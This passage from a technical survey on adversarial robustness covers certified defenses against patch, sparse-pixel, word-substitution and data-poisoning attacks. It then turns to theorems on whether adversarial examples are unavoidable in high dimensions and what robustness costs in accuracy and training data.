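Suppose label A has n_A votes, the runner-up B has n_B, and the attack can reach at most m votes. At worst, all m of them move from A to B, which leaves A with n_A − m and B with n_B + m. So A still wins if

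$$n_A-n_B>2m.$$

Here an attack leaves most votes unchanged, so counting votes is enough for a proof. Gaussian smoothing needs a theorem about probabilities because an attack can shift every noisy copy a little.

### Stickers and other patches

An adversarial patch is a small region, usually modelled as a square, for which the attacker chooses the location and every pixel value. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) applied the counting argument to this threat model.

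For example, a network can classify a CIFAR-10 photograph from a vertical band of four columns, with everything else blanked out. Moving the band across the picture, wrapping around at the edge, gives 32 votes. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels overlaps the band in 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 positions, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe. If "cat" beats "dog" by 25 votes to 7, no patch of this size can change the result. Because there are only 32 positions, the program can check them all, which makes the certificate certain rather than very likely.

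This method certified about 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against a 5 × 5 patch, up from 30.3% for a defense based on interval bounds. But a classifier given only a narrow strip of each image makes many errors, especially on datasets with many classes.

### Double masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gives the classifier most of the image. The defense uses a set of masks, each covering part of the image, chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is.

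For an image of 224 × 224 pixels and a patch of 32 × 32, about 2% of the area, masks of 64 × 64 pixels placed at most 33 pixels apart are enough to ensure that at least one fully covers the patch, wherever it is. Along one axis, the first mask covers pixels 0 to 63. The first patch position it doesn't fully cover is pixels 33 to 64, which the second mask covers because it starts at pixel 33. Six positions along each axis give 36 masks.

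The defense first classifies the 36 masked copies. If they all get the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority label, adds every mask in turn as a second mask, and classifies the results. If all the results get the same label as that copy, the defense returns that label. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority label.

To certify a test image, the program checks that the classifier gives the correct label under each mask alone and under each pair of masks, 666 combinations. For the proof, let M be a mask that hides the patch. The attacked image under M is identical to the clean image under M, so the classifier labels it correctly.

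- The 36 copies can't all agree on a wrong label, because the copy under M has the correct one.
- A copy with a wrong label can't pass the second round. Adding M hides the patch and gives a clean image under two masks, which gets the correct label, so the results don't all match.
- The defense can't fall back on a wrong majority. In that case the copy under M would be in the minority, and it would already have passed the second round, since every further mask leaves a clean image under two masks.

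The proof makes no assumptions about the network and doesn't require bounds on its arithmetic. The same pixels enter the same program, so rounding errors, which are a problem for other verifiers, don't matter as long as the program is deterministic.

The classifier must be trained to recognise images under two masks. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on images with masks placed where they did the most damage. The smoothed vision transformer, from *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), votes over strips of the image with a better network. The table compares the methods for patches covering 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image or 2% of an ImageNet image.

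| Defense | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 certified | ImageNet standard | ImageNet certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing | 83.8% | 57.6% | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| Smoothed vision transformer | 90.8% | 67.6% | 73.2% | 38.2% |
| PatchCleanser | 98.7% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser, training of Saha and colleagues | 98.8% | 92.0% | 82.0% | 63.1% |

PatchCleanser's standard accuracy is only slightly lower than that of the same kind of network without a defense, which gets 99.0% on CIFAR-10 and 84.8% on ImageNet. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes 38 to 40 hours, or about three seconds each.

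In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure for ImageNet, 75.5%, with only one round of masking. But they prove only that at least k masks cover each possible patch, not that the final vote withstands an attack. Their rule returns a label that appears exactly k times, and otherwise the majority label. An attacker who controls the result wherever the patch stays visible could leave the correct label on one extra masked copy. That label would then appear k + 1 times, so the rule would return the wrong majority label. The 75.5% is therefore not yet a certified accuracy in the sense used here.

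### Where masking fails

Masks can hide what the classifier has to recognise. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained networks, it certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of test images. One of these networks misclassified 50% to 59% of signs when a single mask covered the centre, and the defense certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, since 30, 50 and 80 look alike without their digits.

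Training on masked signs raised certified accuracy to 60.0%, and accuracy on unaltered signs was 93.7%. When Saxena and colleagues attacked the signs with real patches, the defended network classified 85.7% of them correctly, so its true robust accuracy lies between 60.0% and 85.7%. Part of this gap probably comes from the proof method, because each mask hides over three times as many pixels as the patch. But no defense could certify every sign against larger patches, since a sticker big enough to cover the digits could also show different digits.

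PatchCleanser's certificate also starts from a clean image. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved that if a patch changes the unprotected classifier's label on a certified image, the attacked image can never pass the same check. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, which breaks the required agreement. A system in use may therefore return the right answer without being able to tell that the guarantee applies.

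MRCert solves this by testing combinations of up to four masks. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the area. MRCert recovered and certified the correct label for 35.1% of the images that then fooled the unprotected network, while PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none. On clean images, the extra masks lower certified accuracy from PatchCURE's 63.5% to 57.8% for 16 × 16 patches, and from 53.4% to 39.5% for 32 × 32 patches.

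A single square patch covering up to 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image meets all three tests for a closed threat model. The proof covers every such patch, several research groups have worked with it since 2021, and the defense has 98.8% standard accuracy and 92.0% certified accuracy. The proof is equally sound on ImageNet, but over a third of images there get no certificate, which is too many for most security uses.

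The threat model is also narrow. The defender must know an upper limit on the patch's size, and the guarantee can disappear if the limit is too low. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* notes that PatchGuard, an earlier defense, has no certified robustness against a patch even slightly larger than its limit. Defending against several patches is harder still, and remains an open problem. PatchCURE can't certify any 224 × 224 image against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels or more.

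### A few scattered pixels or words

An attacker who may change any 25 pixels is much stronger than one who must keep them together in a 5 × 5 square. Spread-out pixels can reach all 32 bands in the example above, in which case the vote provides no guarantee.

A defender can instead show the network a random selection of pixels and blank out the rest. Suppose each copy of a CIFAR-10 photograph shows 50 of its 1,024 pixels. If the attacker changes m pixels, the share of copies that show at least one of them is

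$$\Delta=1-\binom{1024-m}{50}\Big/\binom{1024}{50}.$$

For five pixels this is 22%, so a label with more than 72% of the votes is safe. For 14 pixels it exceeds 50%, and even a unanimous vote no longer gives a certificate. Showing fewer pixels allows certificates against attacks on more pixels but makes the picture harder to recognise. There are too many selections to try them all, so the program samples them and accepts a small risk of error, as with Gaussian smoothing. The proof covers every attack on a fixed number of pixels, but the method loses useful accuracy once that number exceeds a handful.

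Text classifiers face a similar attack. Mangal and colleagues describe how swapping a few words for synonyms can change a classifier's label for a review from positive to negative. A defender can list the allowed substitutes for each word, but even 20 words with five substitutes each give 6²⁰ versions, more than 3 quadrillion.

Interval bound propagation can cover every combination of word substitutions at once. A language classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, so a verifier can draw a box around the lists for a word and its substitutes, then calculate bounds on the output. Another defense has the classifier vote on many copies of the text, each with most of the words hidden. If each copy of a 200-word review shows 20 random words, at least one of three changed words appears in 27% of the copies. A label with more than 77% of the votes therefore keeps its majority whatever the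 new words are.

These proofs are valid for their own sets of changes, but people who want to fool a text filter can go beyond a list of synonyms by rephrasing a sentence, adding words or leaving some out. Cullen and colleagues mention newer certificates based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. These cover more attacks, but a complete paraphrase can keep the meaning and still be many edits away from the original. So word substitution fails the first test whenever the attacker may write freely.

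### Poisoned training data

A poisoning attack changes the examples a model learns from. Here too the attacker may completely control a few items, so the counting argument applies to the training set. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses it in a defense usually called DPA, which divides the training examples into separate groups, trains one classifier on each group, and returns the label with the most votes.

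A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each example to a group using only the example itself. Adding or removing one example therefore changes only one group and at most one vote. Training must also be deterministic, so that an unchanged group always produces the same classifier.

Suppose there are 250 classifiers, and 150 vote "cat", 80 vote "dog" and 20 vote for other labels. Each poisoned group can move one vote from "cat" to "dog", which cuts the lead of 70 by two. After 34 moves "cat" still leads by 116 to 114. After 35 the vote is tied at 115. DPA breaks ties in favour of the label that comes first in a fixed list, so the prediction tolerates 35 changes if "cat" comes before "dog" and 34 if it doesn't. In general,

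$$\text{tolerated changes}=\left\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where t is 0 if A wins ties and 1 if B does.

These changes are insertions and deletions. An altered example counts as one change if it stays in its group, as when only its label changes and the hash function ignores labels. If the alteration moves it to another group, it counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so the same vote may tolerate only 17 altered examples.

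The guarantee doesn't require the user to know which examples are poisoned, or whether any are. If the vote on the existing training set tolerates 35 changes and the attacker made at most 35, the clean training set would have given the same prediction. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, in which a hidden pattern in the input triggers an error, provided the attacker needs poisoned examples to create them. It doesn't protect against a dishonest trainer, who controls the whole procedure.

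Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, or 0.018% of its training set. More groups would limit the effect of each poisoned image but leave each classifier with less to learn from. With 250 groups, each CIFAR-10 classifier gets only about 200 photographs.

Researchers have since tightened the certificates. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several classifiers. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many false labels each classifier can tolerate, instead of assuming that one is enough to change its vote. It finds that a few robust classifiers can give stronger guarantees than very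 many weak ones. The calculation is exact only for sufficiently wide networks and covers only changed labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the voting method to networks of linked items by assigning each link or label to one group.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that no defense can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, where n is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner needs to predict an input accurately. With 50,000 photographs and a learner that needs 1,000, the limit would be around 50, up to a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, DPA with the most efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, and much larger guarantees would require learners that need fewer examples.

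Provable defenses against poisoning pass the first test and do well on the second, because other researchers have used and extended DPA's simple proof for years. They fail the third on CIFAR-10, where only about half of the test images have a certificate against nine insertions.

### Rotations and other geometric changes

Rotating or shifting a picture can change every pixel a lot, so neither norm certificates nor vote counting helps much. But the attacker can adjust only one number in a rotation, the angle, and two in a shift.

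Shifts by whole pixels are easy to check completely, because moving a picture by up to three pixels in each direction gives only 7 × 7 = 49 versions, and a verifier can run the network on all of them. Rotation angles vary continuously, so the verifier has to divide them into short ranges, calculate how much each pixel can vary within a range, and bound the network's output for that range. Shorter ranges give tighter bounds but require more checks, and the number of checks multiplies when the attacker can also change the size, position and lighting.

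Whole-pixel shifts within a small limit pass the first two tests because the proof consists of running the classifier on every possible shift. Whether they pass the third depends only on how well the classifier handles shifted pictures. Realistic changes of viewpoint remain an open problem, since the camera movements in the 2026 verification competition were far smaller than any real robot's.

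## Are adversarial examples unavoidable in high dimensions?

At a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified training keeps about 35% accuracy. Either the methods are weak or no classifier could do much better. In 2018, several groups proved theorems that point to the second explanation. The theorems cover every classifier, so they would be impossibility results for photographs if photographs satisfied their assumptions.

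The theorems rely on concentration of measure, a property of many probability distributions in high dimensions. In such a distribution, almost all of the probability lies close to any region that holds a substantial share of it. If a classifier's errors form such a region, almost every input is close to one that the classifier gets wrong.

### The Gaussian case

Suppose each input is a list of n independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, and a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong. The errors might be exactly the inputs whose first number is above 2.33. The median input has a first number of 0, so an attacker has to raise that number by 2.33, whatever n is. A typical input has a length of about √n, which is 55 in 3,072 dimensions, so the attack is only about 4% as long as the input.

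Other error regions are even easier to reach. Suppose the classifier instead fails on the longest 1% of inputs. In 3,072 dimensions, the standard deviation of input length is about 0.7, so the longest 1% start only 1.65 above the median length.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use as their main tool, proves that no region is harder to reach than one with a flat boundary. If the errors have probability Φ(a), then

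$$\Pr\big[\text{an error lies within L2 distance }\eta\big]\;\ge\;\Phi(a+\eta).$$

For an error rate of 1%, a is −2.33, so half of all inputs are within 2.33 of an error and 99% are within 4.65. The radius formula for randomized smoothing comes from the same geometry.

Higher accuracy raises the limit on the median distance only slowly. The median distance can be at most 4.75 with one error in a million inputs, and at most 6.0 with one in a billion.

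### Spheres, and a general proof

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial task in which a classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, an input lies on. The spheres are in n = 500 dimensions. The paper proves that if a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. For an error rate of 1% this is 0.10, while two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

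"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network on 50 million points to tell two concentric spheres apart, and the network made no mistakes on 20 million test points. An attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly sampled points.

Yet measuring the input's length solves the task perfectly. A network that squares its internal values instead of applying ReLUs learned a perfect boundary from the same amount of data and had no adversarial examples. The theorem also stops mattering before the error rate reaches zero. At about one error in 100 billion, the limit on the average distance reaches 0.3, the gap between the spheres.

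*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to every concentrated distribution. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than distance b from a region with at least half the probability. If a classifier's error rate is above α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within distance b of a misclassified input.

To prove this, suppose that inputs further than b from every error have at least half the probability. Then all but a share α(b) of inputs lie within b of this group. The errors have a larger share than α(b), so at least one of them lies within b of the group, which is a contradiction. More than half of inputs therefore lie within b of an error, and so all but a share α(b) lie within 2b of one.

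The proof works for any measure of distance, including the number of values the attacker changes. If all 3,072 values of an input were independent and the error rate were 1%, an attacker could reach an error from half of all inputs by changing at most 128 values. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that when the values are independent, attackers can also find these errors in polynomial time as long as the error rate is not negligible. A defense therefore could not rely on the search being computationally hard.

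Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, found one condition that covers Gaussians, spheres and smooth transformations of Gaussians. Under this condition, robust accuracy on a class with noise level σ and error rate μ starts to collapse once the attacker can move further than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\mu)}.$$

For an error rate of 1% this is 3.03σ, slightly weaker than the exact Gaussian result.

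These bounds imply little about L-infinity attacks. In the first Gaussian example, the attacker has to raise one particular number by 2.33 standard deviations, and changing the others doesn't help. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about a quarter of the brightness range, so a change of 8/255 is about an eighth of a standard deviation. The Gaussian example also contradicts Dohmatob's L-infinity version of the bound, in which a limit √n times smaller is enough.

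### Theorems that need no errors

A perfect classifier escapes the results about error regions. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that covers perfect classifiers too, with these assumptions:

- Every input is a point in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, like an image with n brightness values.
- Each class c has a probability density with a finite maximum U_c. A class that fills the cube evenly has U_c = 1, and a more tightly packed class has a larger U_c.
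- The classifier gives every point in the cube a label, and gives label c to at most half of the cube's volume.

Draw an image x from class c. With probability at least

$$1-U_c\Big(1-\Phi\big(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon\big)\Big),$$

either the classifier mislabels x, or some change with an L2 length of at most ε gives x a different label. (Shafahi and colleagues also print a simpler bound containing exp(−2πε²), but their proof supports only exp(−πε²).)

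The proof starts from the points that don't have label c, which fill at least half of the cube. An isoperimetric inequality for cubes shows that the points further than ε from this region have a total volume of at most 1 − Φ(√(2π) ε). Only images at those points are safe, so a random image from the class is safe with probability at most U_c times that volume.

If a class filled the cube evenly, the usual L2 limit of 0.5 would be enough to attack at least 89% of its images, however many pixels they had. But the result is extremely sensitive to U_c. If a class instead evenly filled only the darker half of the brightness range, U_c in 3,072 dimensions would be 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. The theorem would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26, which is more than the typical distance of 23 between two random points in the cube. Photographs are packed much more tightly than this hypothetical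 class, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

Fawzi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a smooth generator produces the images. The generator turns a list z of d independent Gaussian numbers into a picture, and moving z by a distance t changes the picture by at most Lt. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, then the share with a differently labelled picture within η is at least

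$$1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

At η = 2L, this is 83%. They also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree share many adversarial changes, which may help explain why attacks on one network often fool another.

Both theorems apply to every change of label, even when the new label is correct. If a generator can turn a cat into a dog through a smooth series of pictures, the true label has to change somewhere along the way. For data of this kind, a small change to a picture can change its correct label, so a classifier that reproduces the correct labels cannot be robust.

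Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with 100 latent variables on CIFAR-10. Their bound implied that changes of at most 10% of an image's L2 length could alter the label of a quarter of the images. A CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of roughly 30, so this is a change of about 3, six times the usual limit. An adversarially trained network was far more fragile than the theorem requires, failing on a quarter of the images at 0.2% of their length, one fiftieth of the bound.

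### Measuring concentration in real images

High dimension alone does not make images vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the handwritten digits of MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. They proved that the L2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly b, as do the images' L2 norms. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training, so the variety of the images seems to matter more than their dimension.

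In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated how much adversarial vulnerability is unavoidable on real datasets because of concentration. They searched for the hypothetical error region that would be hardest for an attacker to reach. For L-infinity attacks, they drew boxes around dense clusters of training images and counted everything outside the boxes as an error. They then measured how many test images were already outside the boxes and how many more an attacker could move outside with an allowed change.

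The table compares these regions with the errors of robust networks of the time.

| Dataset and limit | Region: no attack | Region: under attack | Network: no attack | Network: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, L2 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

On MNIST with L-infinity perturbations, the network's error under attack was already close to that of the best region found. On CIFAR-10, concentration could explain at most 29 of the 53 percentage points of error under attack. Another CIFAR-10 region grew from 5.9% to 18.1%. The best empirical defense has since cut the error under attack to about 25%, which closes much of the gap.

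The true minimum could be even lower than 18.1%, because a better search might find a region that grows less. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searches regions with flat boundaries. This choice can make a large difference for L-infinity attacks. For example, if a classifier fails only when one particular pixel is brighter than some threshold, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 can cause new errors only on images in which that pixel is within eight levels of the threshold.

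No sensible classifier would fail in that pattern, so concentration measured this way may understate the real difficulty. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore restricts the search to regions where the correct labels are uncertain enough. Any such restriction makes the estimate more realistic, but the estimate no longer applies to every classifier.

### Classes that lie far apart

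If images from different classes were very close together, no classifier could be robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured these distances in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN, and a subset of ImageNet. Except for a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures, images with different labels were more than twice the usual attack radius apart.

This means a perfectly robust classifier exists for those images. It gives every altered picture the label of the nearest original in the dataset. If the attacker moved the picture by at most r and originals with different labels are more than 2r apart, the picture is within r of its own original and more than r from every original with a different label, so the nearest original has the correct label.

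That classifier needs the test images and their labels in advance, so it is no use for new photographs. It would also sometimes contradict human judgement, because some images attacked at 8/255 no longer look like their original class, even though no image of another class in the dataset is nearby. The measurement therefore shows that the datasets don't make robustness impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone can learn a robust classifier from the training images.

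*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a set of tiny volume. The paper calls such a class concentrated, but this property is different from concentration of measure.

The result follows from how volume behaves in high dimensions. An image is safe only if every change of size up to ε keeps its label, so the safe images form a core at least ε from the boundary of the region with that label. When there are many dimensions, shrinking a region even slightly removes almost all its volume. A ball in 3,072 dimensions keeps only about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume when its radius shrinks by 1%. A class can therefore be mostly safe only if most of its images lie in this small core.

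Small volume alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could share the same small set. But if each class has its own set containing nearly all its images, and these sets are more than 2ε apart, labeling each image by its nearest set gives a robust classifier. Photographs plausibly come close to this, since almost all random arrangements of pixels look like noise. How close they come at a given ε is unknown, because nobody has an exact description of the distribution of photographs.

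### People as evidence

A theorem that holds for every classifier also holds for people classifying images. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision is robust to small changes in an image, then no smooth generator with a very large number of latent dimensions can describe natural images. People easily recognise most pictures that fool ordinary networks, which is good evidence that photographs don't meet the assumptions of the strongest theorems.

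Some of the attacked images that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network also misled people, so human robustness has limits. Those attacks were built against networks. Nobody can calculate gradients through a person's visual system, so nobody has run a white-box attack on a person. By the standards applied to other defenses, human vision is an empirical defense that has faced only transferred attacks. Human performance makes high robust accuracy against small changes plausible but doesn't prove that it is possible.

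### What the theorems forbid

The theorems show that a classifier with a noticeable error rate can't be robust on data such as high-dimensional Gaussians, and that no classifier can be robust when the classes fill much of the cube. They don't rule out high robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because photographs are packed too tightly into a small part of the cube and the bounds are weak for L-infinity changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

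The assumptions do hold when the randomness comes from added noise or random weights rather than from the photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the Gaussian inequality to images with added noise, where the distribution is Gaussian by construction. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph wrong, then at least half of all the copies are within an L2 distance of 0.23 of an error. Raising that median distance to 0.5 requires an error rate below one in three million. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses a related inequality for rotations to prove that various image networks with random weights have adversarial examples, but the proof does not cover trained networks.

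The same argument applies to training sets, because their examples are usually close to independent draws. Suppose a deterministic training method mislabels a certain test image for 1% of all possible training sets of 50,000 examples. The inequality that Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody use implies that, for at least half of all training sets, an attacker can cause the same mistake by replacing at most 515 examples. The replacements can all have correct labels, so checking labels would not reveal the attack. A defense that leaves a 1% failure rate on an image therefore cannot guarantee its label against 515 replacements for more than half of training sets.

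## What does robustness cost in accuracy, data, size and computation?

The theorems in the previous section do not rule out an image classifier that is both accurate and robust. Such a classifier might still need far more training data, a much larger network or more computing time than anyone has, and it might lose some accuracy on unaltered images. Researchers have proved that each of these drawbacks can be unavoidable, but their proofs rely on assumptions that photographs may not meet.

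### Accuracy on unaltered inputs

The best empirical defense on CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, about six percentage points below the best ordinary classifier. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which such a loss is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and d weak features. Each weak feature is ηy plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

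One weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all of them predicts it reliably. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so if η = 3/√d, the average is centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η can move that center to three standard deviations on the wrong side, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. With 3,072 weak features, 2η is only about 0.11. A change that small can't flip the strong feature, whose two values are 2 apart, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

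No classifier can do well on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right with probability p, then

$$\text{standard accuracy}\ge 1-\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76%.

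The limit exists because most attacked inputs look like rare ordinary ones. Take an input with label +1 whose strong feature is correct. After the attack, its weak features point to −1, so it looks like an ordinary input with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. These conflicting inputs make up 5% of ordinary data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of them. Under attack, 95% of inputs look like this and following the weak features is always wrong, so the classifier is right on at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all attacked inputs. Getting the other 5% right would not raise this limit, because the classifier would then mislabel ordinary inputs that are much more common.

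More training data doesn't help, because the conflict is in the data distribution. But this argument applies only to classes that overlap, and the classes in the standard image datasets are well separated. The nearest-image classifier in the previous section shows that separated classes need no trade-off. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* also proves that a smooth function is enough. If two classes are at least 2r apart, the sign of some function with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r near the data classifies them accurately and robustly.

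Tsipras and colleagues point out that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may get part of their accuracy from weak features and lose that part when training makes them ignore those features. The six-point loss on CIFAR-10 was measured with current methods, and no theorem shows that it is necessary.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies families of classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary between two classes. It proves that robustness to changes of size ε moves the best boundary by at most order √ε, or order ε if the ideal boundary is regular enough. This shift vanishes as the attack shrinks, but the theorem does not measure how many images end up on the wrong side of the boundary. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian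 Mixtures* (2026) proves that, except in a special case, the adversarially trained models it studies lose a fixed amount of standard accuracy even with unlimited data.

A defender can also accept a weaker form of robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes probabilistic robustness, which lets a small share of the allowed input changes cause errors. This eases the trade-off in theory and in practice, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker, who will search for those changes.

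### Training data

In 2018, the best adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 could fit the whole training set under attack but labelled only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues suspected that the training set was too small. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), they proved that robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning, using two classes of Gaussian data in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ.

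Suppose the data has 10,000 dimensions, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 5. A learner with one example can multiply it by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The score of a new input then averages about 10,000 in favour of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right.

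An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 lowers the score by half the sum of the absolute weights. The average absolute weight is about 4, mostly because of noise from the one training example, so the attack lowers the score by about 20,000 and the classifier is almost always wrong. Averaging ten examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √10. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 7,500, and the classifier is again right more than 99% of the time.

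One example remains enough for ordinary learning even if the noise grows in proportion to the fourth root of d. The number n needed for robust learning grows with the square of the noise, and therefore with √d. For changes of size ε, Schmidt and colleagues proved that

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\;n\;\le\;c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d,$$

where c and c′ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, no learning algorithm of any kind does noticeably better under attack than guessing.

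How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 does not, because rounding undoes any small change. The pixels in images of handwritten digits are nearly all black or white, and adding a rounding step greatly reduced the number of images that robust training required.

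The extra examples don't all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) split the robust error into ordinary mistakes and predictions that change under attack, and only the ordinary mistakes require correct labels to measure. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that unlabeled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement expected from the same number of labeled images.

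Generated images can also supply the missing data, as *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) showed. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reached 70.69% robust accuracy at 8/255 using images from a diffusion model and no outside photographs. So the original 50,000 training photographs contained enough information to go far beyond 47%, but adversarial training on them alone had not extracted it.

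Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for similar Gaussian and binary data, extra examples can at first widen the gap in standard accuracy between robust and ordinary classifiers.

### When the right classifier lies outside the class

Learning theory also studies how many examples are enough for every possible data distribution. For ordinary learning, this number depends on the VC dimension of the class of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way using two labels. If the VC dimension is finite, a learner with enough training examples can succeed by picking any classifier in the class that fits them.

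Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that every class of finite VC dimension can be learned robustly, whatever the perturbation set, but that the learner must sometimes return a classifier from outside the class.

Their construction can be illustrated with 3m pictures of cats whose perturbation sets don't overlap. For every choice of m pictures, the class contains one classifier that labels everything "cat" except for one altered version of each chosen picture. No two classifiers mislabel the same altered version. This class has VC dimension 1 because no two inputs can receive all four combinations of labels.

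Suppose that only 2m of the pictures occur, and that one classifier in the class is robust on all of them. A learner with m training examples has seen at most half of these pictures. Any classifier it picks fails on m pictures. It can pick one that is robust on the pictures it has seen, but it can't tell which of the others will occur, so on average its classifier fails on at least a quarter of future inputs. A majority vote among any three of the classifiers never fails, because no two of them share an error, but that vote is not in the class. Montasser and colleagues combined such constructions for every m into one class of VC dimension 1. No number of examples is enough for a learner that must pick a classifier from this class.

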